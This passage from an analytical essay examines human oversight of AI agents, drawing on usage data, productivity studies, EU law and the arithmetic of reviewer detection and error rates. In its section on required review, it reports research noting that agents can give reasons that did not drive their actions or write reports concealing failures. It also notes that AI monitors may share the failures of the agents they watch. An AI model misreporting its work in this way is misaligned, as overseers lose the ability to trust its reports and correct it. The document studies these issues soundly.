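The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher. The refund agent from the first section makes about five tool calls per complaint, and two of them (the payment and the email) are hard or impossible to undo. A coding agent may edit files a hundred times before it does anything permanent, so sampling individual calls gives it far more weight, as Anthropic acknowledges. If the average task took 25 calls, one irreversible call in 125 would mean one irreversible action for every five tasks.

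The 73% figure probably overstates the human involvement in the records. The researchers checked Claude's classifications and found that it was nearly always right when it said no human was involved, but it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. For instance, an agent that moderates users' messages reads human text without anyone supervising it. The figure also misses any later review by a customer's staff, which would happen outside the records Anthropic can see. "In some way" covers much more than approval gates, so the figure does not mean that people approve 73% of actions.

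To protect privacy, the researchers excluded clusters with too few calls or customers, so rare uses are missing. If one company had given an agent unsupervised control of something dangerous, that use wouldn't appear. The sample also covers only one provider, whose own model did the rating.

I trust these data on the broad pattern that most agent actions are small steps in software work. They are much weaker evidence of how often agents do something serious.

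### How users supervise a coding agent

Anthropic can follow whole sessions of Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users have to approve each action by default, but can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

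The researchers conclude that people move from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt. But not every interruption catches an error. About 32% supplied missing context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. The data don't show how many errors went unnoticed under either arrangement, so they can't establish that approval worked or that monitoring works as well.

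Some of the change may come from differences between experienced users and other users. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. They may also attempt harder tasks, which need more intervention.

In calls from other companies' agents, human involvement falls as tasks get more complex. Claude classified 87% of calls on minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, as having some human involvement, compared with 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. But IMDA's framework treats complexity as a reason to expect more errors, so human involvement seems to be lowest on the tasks where errors are most likely.

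The agent makes up for some of this by stopping to ask. Claude Code asks clarifying questions more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. It most often stops to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops are requests for approval or confirmation. Asking helps only when the model detects that something is uncertain. In the tablet case, the agent asked the customer to confirm a refund without detecting that it broke the shop's rules.

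### Later measurements

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed them to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average. A user who reviews those actions is therefore mostly judging the agent's choices.

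The work also moved closer to live systems. Operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions, while fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. Sessions with novices at the task reached "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users at intermediate level or above. A session counts as a verified success only if Claude judges that it succeeded and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests. The measure doesn't cover what happened to the code afterwards.

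OpenAI's figures show people delegating larger tasks to agents. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, whose weekly users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. A model estimated these durations from a small sample of users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data.

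Some people now supervise several agents at once. In one week in June, nearly 28.6% of Codex users inside OpenAI ran five or more at the same time at least once. This was much less common at other organisations, where about two-thirds of users never ran two at once. Johnston and colleagues regard OpenAI as an unusually favourable environment, with no limits on use and staff who know the models well, so its employees are an example of heavy rather than typical use.

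In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute studied 177,436 tools from many providers, all published for the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software. The share of downloads that went to tools that change something, rather than just read or analyse it, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions are growing fast.

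This is consistent with 0.8% of calls being irreversible, because editing a file changes something but is usually easy to undo. Downloads are a loose proxy for use, since each installation counts once regardless of how often an agent calls the tool, if at all. Stein also had download data for only about a fifth of the packages. The measure of stakes comes from a survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect others, so it describes the occupation a tool supports rather than the tool itself.

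His most useful finding for oversight is that general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, make up 14% of the tools but 45% of the downloads. An agent that can use a browser can do much of what its user can do there, so it is hard to tell from its list of tools what actions it can take.

### More code, but not many more releases

Researchers also have the best data on returns for software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The table shows the cumulative effect of adopting autocomplete, an agent that works alongside the developer, and an agent that works independently.

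| Measure | Output after adoption, relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A company would conclude that its developers had become 17 times as productive if it measured lines of code, but only 30% more productive if it counted releases.

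Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks. A person still has to review a pull request and decide when to release the software, and those steps haven't sped up as much as writing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model shows how strong this effect is. Let *A* be the amount of code entering a stage and *H* the human effort there, both starting at 1 and with equal weights (an assumption for illustration):

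$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, output *Y* rises by about 21%, and even if *A* grows without limit, it rises by only 26%. Once code is plentiful, almost any further gain has to come from speeding up the human work or needing less of it.

None of this measures whether the software is good. The closest evidence comes from four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, though by very different amounts. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any marketplace, and a larger share of new apps fail to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to discover them, and Demirer and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't observe software that companies build for internal use, which may be useful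 without ever being released publicly.

The estimates are observational, and the paper hasn't been peer reviewed. Developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just as they start a big project, although the matching and several placebo tests reduce this concern. Experimental evidence on agents is mixed. The paper cites a 2025 randomised trial in which coding agents made experienced developers 19% less productive.

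### Costs and profits

More output doesn't necessarily mean more profit. The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% are scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%. Of the respondents who use AI in their own work, 80% say it has made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents attribute any of their organisation's earnings before interest and tax to AI, about the same as last year, and only about 6% attribute at least 5% of earnings to it and call its impact significant.

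This gap has several possible explanations. People may overestimate their own productivity, or the time they save may go into checking and reworking what the AI produced. Companies also have to pay for the models, and about 20% of respondents say operating costs have limited their use of AI. The survey can't separate these explanations. Its earnings question also covers AI in general rather than agents specifically, and a respondent's impression of what raised profits is weak evidence.

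In service operations, the survey category closest to customer service, 38% of respondents whose organisations use AI there report lower costs. That is the second-highest share of the 11 functions, slightly above software engineering at 33%. For most of them the reduction was modest:

| Cost reduction in service operations | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 10% or less | 25% |
| 11–19% | 6% |
| 20% or more | 7% |

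These figures don't measure whether customers got the right answer. A company could cut costs by processing refunds faster but sending some to the wrong card, or by making complaints so tedious that customers give up. Field studies of AI at work, including one in customer support by Brynjolfsson and others, mostly find task-level productivity gains of 15–50%, according to the literature review by Demirer and colleagues. But most of those estimates concern autocomplete and chatbots, so they are a poor guide to the gains from an agent that settles complaints by itself.

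### How review reduces the time saved

The time a person spends checking an agent's work reduces the gain from using the agent. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple way to calculate by how much. GDPval is OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts in each occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which is which.

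In their calculation, an expert asks the model to do a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task personally if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

$$T = M + R + (1-w)H$$

where *M* is the model's time, *R* is the time to review its work, *w* is the share of outputs that pass, and *H* is the time the expert would need alone.

Suppose a task takes a person six hours, review takes one hour, and 50% of the model's outputs are acceptable. Ignoring the model's time, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 6 = 4 hours, which saves two hours. If the person could recognise the good outputs without reviewing them, the saving would be three hours. If fewer than one in six outputs were acceptable, using the model with review would take longer than doing the task without it.

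On the 220 GDPval tasks in the analysis, experts needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review the model's version. The results for four OpenAI models were:

| Model | Share of outputs better than the expert's | Speed-up with no review | Speed-up with review, one attempt | Speed-up with review, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
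| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 takes a few minutes per task, but an expert who reviews its work and redoes the tasks it fails finishes only 12% faster than one who works alone. An expert who uses GPT-4o this way is slower than one who works alone, and asking the model to try again slows the expert further because every attempt needs another review.

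The calculation counts an output as a success only if it was better than the expert's, but most employers would accept adequate work. Other experts rated only about 29% of the GPT-5 outputs that had lost as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, at most about 18% of all tasks would need redoing, and the work would go about 2.2 times as fast. The gain therefore depends at least as much on the reviewer's standards as on the model.

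GPT-5, the newest of the four, dates from 2025, and stronger models have come out since. A better model raises *w* but doesn't necessarily shorten the review. Even if every output were acceptable, 109 minutes of review would limit the speed-up on these tasks to about 3.7 times. A larger speed-up would require faster review or leaving some outputs unreviewed.

Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which graders found in roughly 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs. In their formula, they also assume that the reviewer never passes a bad output, which matters more for human oversight. If the reviewer in the six-hour example misses half of the unacceptable outputs, only a quarter of the tasks need redoing, and the expected time falls from 4 hours to 2.5. The process looks much more productive, but one task in four is now delivered with unacceptable work that the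 reviewer approved.

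## Three views on human approval

A reviewer who misses half of the bad work may still be better than no reviewer, unless the organisation takes bigger risks because the reviewer is there. People who study agents disagree about how much to rely on human review, and most hold one of three positions. Some want a person to approve every consequential action. Others think reviewers often give required approvals without much scrutiny, so an organisation should have to show that its reviewers catch errors before it relies on them. Agent developers and many safety researchers want to reserve human review for severe or irreversible actions and use limits and monitoring for the rest.

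### Consequential actions should wait for a person

The case for required approval is that risks to people increase as they cede more control to agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reached this conclusion in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* after considering how 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as agents gain autonomy. An agent that misreads a request may choose the wrong tool and then build several more steps on the mistake. Steps that look safe individually can also combine to cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. Someone therefore has to judge the agent's actions while it is running.

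Mitchell and colleagues' analysis is qualitative, drawing on research, surveys, news articles and marketing material. It doesn't measure how often agents cause harm. They also found that some benefits, including efficiency and help for users, grow with autonomy, so a riskier agent can still be worth using. Even if an agent needs checking while it runs, a person doesn't have to do it. In the tablet case, software blocked the refund.

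Supporters of human approval answer that people have judgement that software lacks. The paper's example is a nuclear false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the error only by cross-checking different warning systems.

The example is a good argument for human judgement, but those people had a second source of evidence. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary of a complaint has nothing to check it against, and is more like an officer who rereads the same missile warning. The example is also a single case, which the researchers chose because human judgement worked.

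In the paper, Mitchell and colleagues use "fully autonomous" to mean a system that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The refund agent is one level below that, because it chooses among tools that a developer gave it. Mitchell and colleagues prefer such "semi-autonomous" systems, and say the balance of risk and benefit depends partly on how humans are involved. That conclusion is narrower than "a person should approve every consequential action". Requiring approval for every refund also assumes that the approver would catch enough of the errors, and the paper gives no detection rate.

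### What EU law requires

Supporters of required approval often cite EU law, but neither of its two most relevant provisions sets a general requirement for a person to approve an agent's actions. One is in the AI Act and the other is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

| | AI Act, Article 14 | GDPR, Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | High-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, education and credit assessment | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
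| Main rule | People must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use | People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with three exceptions |
| What a person does | Monitors, interprets, overrides or stops the system | Takes part in the decision or, under two of the exceptions, intervenes if the affected person asks |
| Approval before each action | Only for remote biometric identification | Not as such |

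Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, can interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and can stop it safely. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. A company could meet these requirements with a human on the loop.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, is the exception. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

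Article 14 also says overseers must be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a modest demand, since a clerk can know about the bias and still have it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, an analysis of this provision, argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the shop decides how many refunds a clerk has to approve each hour. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. A regulator can more easily check that a stop button exists than that someone would press it in time.

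Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported that an amendment that entered into force six days earlier moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start in 2028. The European Commission had justified the amendment by citing implementation problems that emerged in its consultations.

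The recruitment agent in the earlier comparison of frameworks would fall under Article 14, because hiring counts as high-risk. The refund agent almost certainly wouldn't, and neither would most coding agents, so the AI Act offers little support for an approval gate on the most common uses of agents.

### The right to a human decision

Some supporters of human decision-making believe that anyone subject to a serious decision is owed a human decision-maker, regardless of how many errors people catch. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's guide, connects the provision with human dignity and says it protects people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

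Suppose a bank's agent wrongly rejects 2% of good loan applicants, and its loan officers wrongly reject 4%. If the officers' only purpose is accuracy, the bank should let the agent decide. If applicants are owed a human decision, the bank still owes each of them someone who can listen, explain and change the outcome. Studies of how often reviewers catch errors can't settle whether applicants are owed that.

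One objection is that this right harms applicants. Human decision-makers turn away twice as many good applicants as the machine does, and some of those applicants would have preferred the machine. The GDPR partly accommodates this objection. Under its chapter on the rights of the data subject, a company may automate a significant decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

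That arrangement puts the human after the decision, so a right to a human decision-maker supports a proper appeals process at least as well as it supports an approval gate. Appeals work for loans, where the bank can reverse a rejection, but they are much less useful if the harm is irreversible by the time anyone hears the appeal.

On the dignity argument, a nominal reviewer is useless even if the machine is never wrong. A loan officer who clicks through 300 rejections a day, for example, hasn't considered any of the applicants. Yet Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a person whose involvement is a formality.

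The right also applies only to decisions about people, so nobody is owed a human decision about whether to release a software update.

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi later welcomed the proposal's absence from an early compromise draft among the member states. The member states have since agreed a negotiating position on the wider package, but talks with the European Parliament start only once Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

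### Required review can give false assurance

Doubts about human oversight are much older than AI agents. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which looked at industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Designers usually automate a job because the system does it better than the operator, yet they expect the operator to check its work. The operator also gets less practice at the job, but has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong.

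Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because extended use of AI wears down the attention, judgement and skill that oversight requires. Two of the three also wrote the 2025 paper against full autonomy.

They argue that agents are especially hard to oversee. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished but also has to decide whether each step is safe. The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. It can also give reasons that didn't drive its actions or write reports that conceal failures. A clerk who reads "customer eligible, refund to card on file" may be checking the agent's description of the case rather than the case itself.

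One objection Mitchell and colleagues consider is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Some of the evidence they cite in reply is also indirect, including self-reports and a study of brain activity in people who used a language model to write essays.

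Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that users rarely study explanations in detail, and that an explanation can be wrong or make people trust a bad answer. Better explanations and logs also would not help a clerk who is tired after six hours of approving refunds.

A further objection is that a worse reviewer doesn't necessarily make the process worse. Suppose the refund agent's error rate falls from 6% to 1%, and the clerk, who now seldom sees an error, catches 20% of them instead of 50%. Ignoring false overrides, the share of cases still wrong after review falls from 3% to 0.8%. Customers are much better off even though the clerk is much less useful. Bainbridge's irony is a strong reason not to credit the clerk with that improvement, but it doesn't show that automation with weak oversight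 does more harm than before.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever reads fluently, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes the next reviewer's job harder. This is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't cite a deployed agent in which the whole loop has occurred. They say developers could guard against it by auditing approvals against an independent measure of oversight quality.

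None of this is an argument for removing the reviewer. Mitchell and colleagues consider human oversight critical because nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and they want developers and employers to support it properly. The IAPP article on humans in the loop is more critical of required oversight and warns that it can at best give a false sense of security and at worst compound the risks. But the article suggests that approving a reimbursement may need a human, while helping a customer find a form doesn't.

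### Who gets the blame

A reviewer can also change who is held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

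One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame. A clerk who approves refunds from an agent's summary is in a similar position. If $5,000 goes to the wrong account, the log will list the clerk as the approver, even though the payment looked correct on the screen.

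Supporters of approval can reply that people are more careful when they are held responsible, and that a payment nobody signed for is worse than one somebody did. This is persuasive if the approver has the time and information to judge the payment and the authority to refuse it. Otherwise, the signature protects the company more than the customer. It also weakens the company's incentive to fix the agent, because an employee takes the blame for the agent's mistakes.

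### How a nominal reviewer can raise total risk

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the technology policy scholar Ben Green, makes the best-known case against relying on required oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies and identified two flaws. People mostly cannot perform the oversight that the policies expect of them, yet the policies still legitimise the use of faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency that might have rejected an algorithm as too unreliable can adopt it on the grounds that an official has the final say.

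Because of the second flaw, a reviewer can increase harm even without making any decision worse. Suppose a shop handles 8,000 small refunds a year and 2,000 large ones. A wrong small refund costs the shop $20, and a wrong large one costs $400. The agent gets 6% of both kinds wrong, while clerks working alone get 3% wrong. At first the shop trusts the agent only with small refunds. It then adds a clerk to approve the agent's decisions and feels safe giving the agent large refunds too.

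| Arrangement | Loss on small refunds | Loss on large refunds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent handles small refunds alone, clerks handle large ones | $9,600 | $24,000 | $33,600 |
| Agent handles both, no review | $9,600 | $48,000 | $57,600 |
| Agent handles both, reviewer catches 50% of errors | $4,800 | $24,000 | $28,800 |
| Agent handles both, reviewer catches 30% of errors | $6,720 | $33,600 | $40,320 |

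With a reviewer who catches 30% of errors, the shop loses 20% more than it did before it had a reviewer. More generally, let *B* be the loss under the old arrangement and *U* the loss that the wider deployment would cause without review. If the reviewer never spoils a correct decision and catches large and small errors equally often, the change reduces losses only if the detection rate *d* satisfies

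$$d > 1 - \frac{B}{U}$$

Here that is about 42%. Comparing the reviewed agent only with the unreviewed one would hide the problem, because even the 30% reviewer saves the shop $17,280 on that comparison.

The example also shows the limits of the argument. If the reviewer catches half of the errors, the agent's losses triple, from $9,600 to $28,800, but the shop's total losses fall because clerks made expensive mistakes too. Someone who looked only at the agent's losses would wrongly conclude that the change was harmful. The effect also disappears if the shop would have let the agent handle large refunds without a reviewer. Whether reviewers make organisations bolder is therefore a factual question, and it is hard to answer because few organisations record what they would have done without one.

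Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide empirical evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only with democratic approval. Canada's directive requires no such evidence for the human decisions it mandates.

The main objection to this proposal is that the old system keeps making mistakes while people gather the evidence. Nobody required evidence that the benefits officers or refund clerks were accurate, so demanding it only for the new arrangement favours the existing one. Also, public approval makes sense for a government agency but not for a shop's refunds.

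A shop could more easily adopt the requirement for evidence. It could give a clerk 200 past refunds that include 40 known errors. If the clerk catches 20, the true detection rate is probably between 35% and 65%. The shop still wouldn't know whether the clerk meets the 42% threshold, but it would know not to plan on 80%. The clerk might also be more careful during a test than on an ordinary afternoon, which would make the result too optimistic.

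### Saving human attention for the worst mistakes

Supporters of selective approval agree with most of the critics' points about tired reviewers, and conclude that people should review less. Anthropic lets users of its apps set each of an agent's actions to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". A user can let the agent read a calendar but require approval before it sends an invitation. The model's instructions can add rules, such as flagging any expense above $100.

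Many researchers and officials hold a similar view. In July 2026, after a meeting in Singapore, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries published a joint statement on AI safety research, with a companion report on managing agents. The companion report says that as agents' chains of actions grow longer and more complex, people can't approve every action. It recommends that organisations require human decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Organisations would complement these decisions with monitoring, batch reviews and oversight by other AI systems. People should always be able to pause, redirect or stop an agent through controls the agent can't tamper with.

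Reviewing only the large refunds saves the shop money if the extra time raises the clerk's detection rate on them from 50% to above 60%. If the clerk stops reviewing the 8,000 small refunds and spends all the available time on the 2,000 large ones, the shop loses the full $9,600 on small refunds. At a 75% detection rate, it loses $12,000 on large refunds, so its total loss falls from $28,800 to $21,600. But if the clerk misses errors because the screen doesn't show the original payment method, extra time won't help, and the shop loses more than it would if the clerk reviewed every refund.

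The approach also assumes someone can tell in advance which actions are dangerous. This is easy for a $5,000 payment but harder for a sequence of actions. An agent might read a customer list, save part of it to a file and attach the file to a routine email, and only the email would look irreversible. An approver who sees the email without knowing where the file came from could easily approve it. Mitchell and colleagues warned about this kind of combination of individually safe steps in their 2025 paper.

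An agent can cover some of these gaps by asking for help. Anthropic trains its model to pause rather than assume in ambiguous situations, though this helps only when the model notices the ambiguity. Anthropic acknowledges that an agent may misread what the user wants if it never stops, but gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful if it stops at every possible question.

Limits and monitoring are supposed to cover everything else. Limits have an advantage over approval because they work without anyone paying attention. But a monitor often detects a bad action only after it has taken effect. If the monitor is another AI system, it may fail on the same cases as the agent. The Singapore statement warns that people may struggle to verify the oversight itself once AI systems perform it.

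Finally, the companion report recommends giving agents more autonomy as they demonstrate reliability. This is sensible for frequent errors but weak for rare disasters. If one payment in 1,000 causes a serious loss, an agent has a 61% chance of making 500 payments without any such loss. The shop would need about 3,000 payments in a row without a serious loss to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. A new model or tool could also make the old record a poor guide to future reliability.

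### The developers' commercial interest

Anthropic sells agents, and fewer interruptions make an agent more attractive. Customers also save on wages when nobody has to approve routine actions. The company therefore has a financial reason to emphasise approval fatigue and to let agents take many actions without approval.

The Singapore statement isn't fully independent confirmation, because its contributors include employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, and the companion report on agents draws on input from developers. Academics and safety organisations also contributed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who are much more critical of current agents, also recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement.

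Developers' commercial interest is a weak reason to doubt that people tire of prompts, but a better reason to doubt developers' choice of which actions can skip approval. A developer benefits whenever a user works without interruption, while the user or the user's customers usually bear the loss from a bad action. Developers have some incentive to be careful, since they would lose business after a well-publicised disaster, but that incentive is weaker for small losses that nobody traces back to the agent.

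### The factual questions

Evidence about errors can't settle whether people are owed a human decision-maker. Much of the remaining disagreement depends on facts that researchers can measure.

The case for required approval depends first on how many errors review removes and how many it adds. Approval is easy to defend if reviewers catch 80% of errors and rarely spoil correct decisions, but hard to defend if they catch 20%. The average catch rate isn't enough to settle the question, because the few errors reviewers miss may be the serious ones.

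The detection rate may also change as agents handle more work and make fewer mistakes. In an experiment, a participant might review 20 cases, half of them wrong. A clerk who reviews 400 refunds a day from an agent with a 1% error rate will see about four errors, and could approve everything and still be right 99% of the time. If Bainbridge is right, clerks will catch a smaller share of the errors under these conditions. If their detection rate doesn't fall, the critics' case against required review is much weaker.

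Other facts are only visible in deployed systems, such as whether reviewers have the authority to refuse, whether managers punish them for being slow, and whether they take the blame for errors they couldn't have seen. Green's argument about legitimacy depends on whether organisations give agents more power once a reviewer is in place, which is also only visible in deployment.

Finally, another safeguard might catch more errors than human review for the same money. If a software rule already blocks refunds to the wrong payment method, the clerk should get credit only for the errors that the rule misses.

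## How much human review changes error rates

Whether review reduces the number of errors depends on how often the agent is wrong. With *e*, *d* and *f* again standing for the agent's error rate, the detection rate and the false override rate, the share of cases still wrong after review is

$$r = e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reviewer catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. For 1,000 cases, the results would be:

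| Agent's errors | Errors missed | Errors added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10%) | 40 | 18 | 58 (5.8%) |
| 50 (5%) | 20 | 19 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 20 (2%) | 8 | 19.6 | 27.6 (2.76%) |
| 10 (1%) | 4 | 19.8 | 23.8 (2.38%) |

This reviewer nearly halves the errors of an agent that is wrong 10% of the time, but increases the errors of one that is wrong 2% of the time by more than a third. The reviewer introduces about the same number of errors in every row, because nearly all of the agent's outputs are correct in each. Even if the agent were perfect, this reviewer would leave 2% of cases wrong.

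Review breaks even when the reviewer fixes as many errors as they add:

$$ed = (1-e)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = \frac{f}{d+f}$$

This reviewer breaks even at an agent error rate of 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. Review reduces errors if the agent is wrong more often than that, and increases them if it is wrong less often. The clerk in the first section, who caught half of the errors and spoiled 1% of the correct decisions, breaks even at about 2%, so review helped at an error rate of 6% but not at 1%.

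A reviewer with a high detection rate can still have a high break-even point. One who catches 90% of errors but spoils 5% of correct outputs breaks even at an error rate of 5.3%, while one who catches 30% of errors and spoils 0.2% of correct outputs breaks even at 0.7%.

An organisation can use this result without knowing *e*, *d* or *f*. It can sample the cases that a reviewer changed and have someone establish the right answer in each. If the reviewer corrected more errors than they introduced, review is reducing errors. The sample leaves out the errors the reviewer missed, so the organisation can't use it to judge whether the remaining error rate is acceptable.

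### Rejecting an action and replacing it

The formula assumes that the reviewer can replace the agent's answer with their own, but at many approval gates they can only accept or reject it. Rejecting a correct refund makes the customer wait but doesn't send money to the wrong card. The share of cases with a wrong payment after review is therefore *e*(1 − *d*), which is never higher than *e*.

If the illustrative reviewer could only reject, and the agent were wrong 2% of the time, wrong payments would fall from 20 to 8 per 1,000. The reviewer would also block about 20 correct refunds, so somebody would still have to settle about 32 cases, including the 12 wrong refunds blocked. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what happens when the agent's action is blocked. A late refund is an annoyance, but wrongly rejecting a security fix leaves a system open to attack.

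A reviewer who can replace the AI's decision can correct an error, but can also replace it with another error. A clerk might notice that the tablet refund shouldn't go to the Mastercard and then send it to a different card that the shop's policy also forbids. If a clerk notices 60% of the errors but mishandles one in six of those, only 50% of the errors are corrected.

Review can also lower risk while raising the number of errors. Suppose the agent's errors cost $500 each on average because money goes to the wrong account, while the clerk's cost $20 each because a customer has to complain again. With an agent that is wrong 2% of the time, the illustrative reviewer raises the number of errors from 20 to about 28 per 1,000. But the loss falls from $10,000 to about $4,400, since only 8 of the expensive errors remain. In general, losses fall if

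$$e \, d \, L_a > (1-e) \, f \, L_r$$

where *L<sub>a</sub>* is the average loss from the errors the reviewer catches and *L<sub>r</sub>* is the average loss from the errors the reviewer adds. In this example, review reduces losses as long as an added error costs less than about 61% as much as a caught one. The inequality can also go the other way. A clerk who catches only trivial errors, and occasionally approves a large refund that the agent had rightly refused, could reduce the number of errors and still lose the shop money.

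### Errors over many steps

Small error rates accumulate when a task has many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of an error, the chance of at least one error in 50 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 39.5\%$$

If a person reviews every step and catches 60% of the errors, the chance of an error per step falls to 0.4%, and the chance for the whole task becomes

$$1 - 0.996^{50} \approx 18.2\%$$

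The 50 reviews cut the chance of a flawed task by about half, but nearly one task in five still contains an error. Lowering that share to 5% would require the reviewer to catch about 90% of the errors at every step. These figures also assume that the reviewer never replaces a correct step with a wrong one. If the reviewer did so for 2% of the correct steps, the chance of at least one error would rise to about 70%, far worse than with no review.

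A single review at the end can do about as well as 50 reviews along the way. If the final reviewer catches 60% of flawed tasks and fixes them completely, 15.8% of tasks remain flawed. But a final review comes too late to stop a refund the agent paid at step 12.

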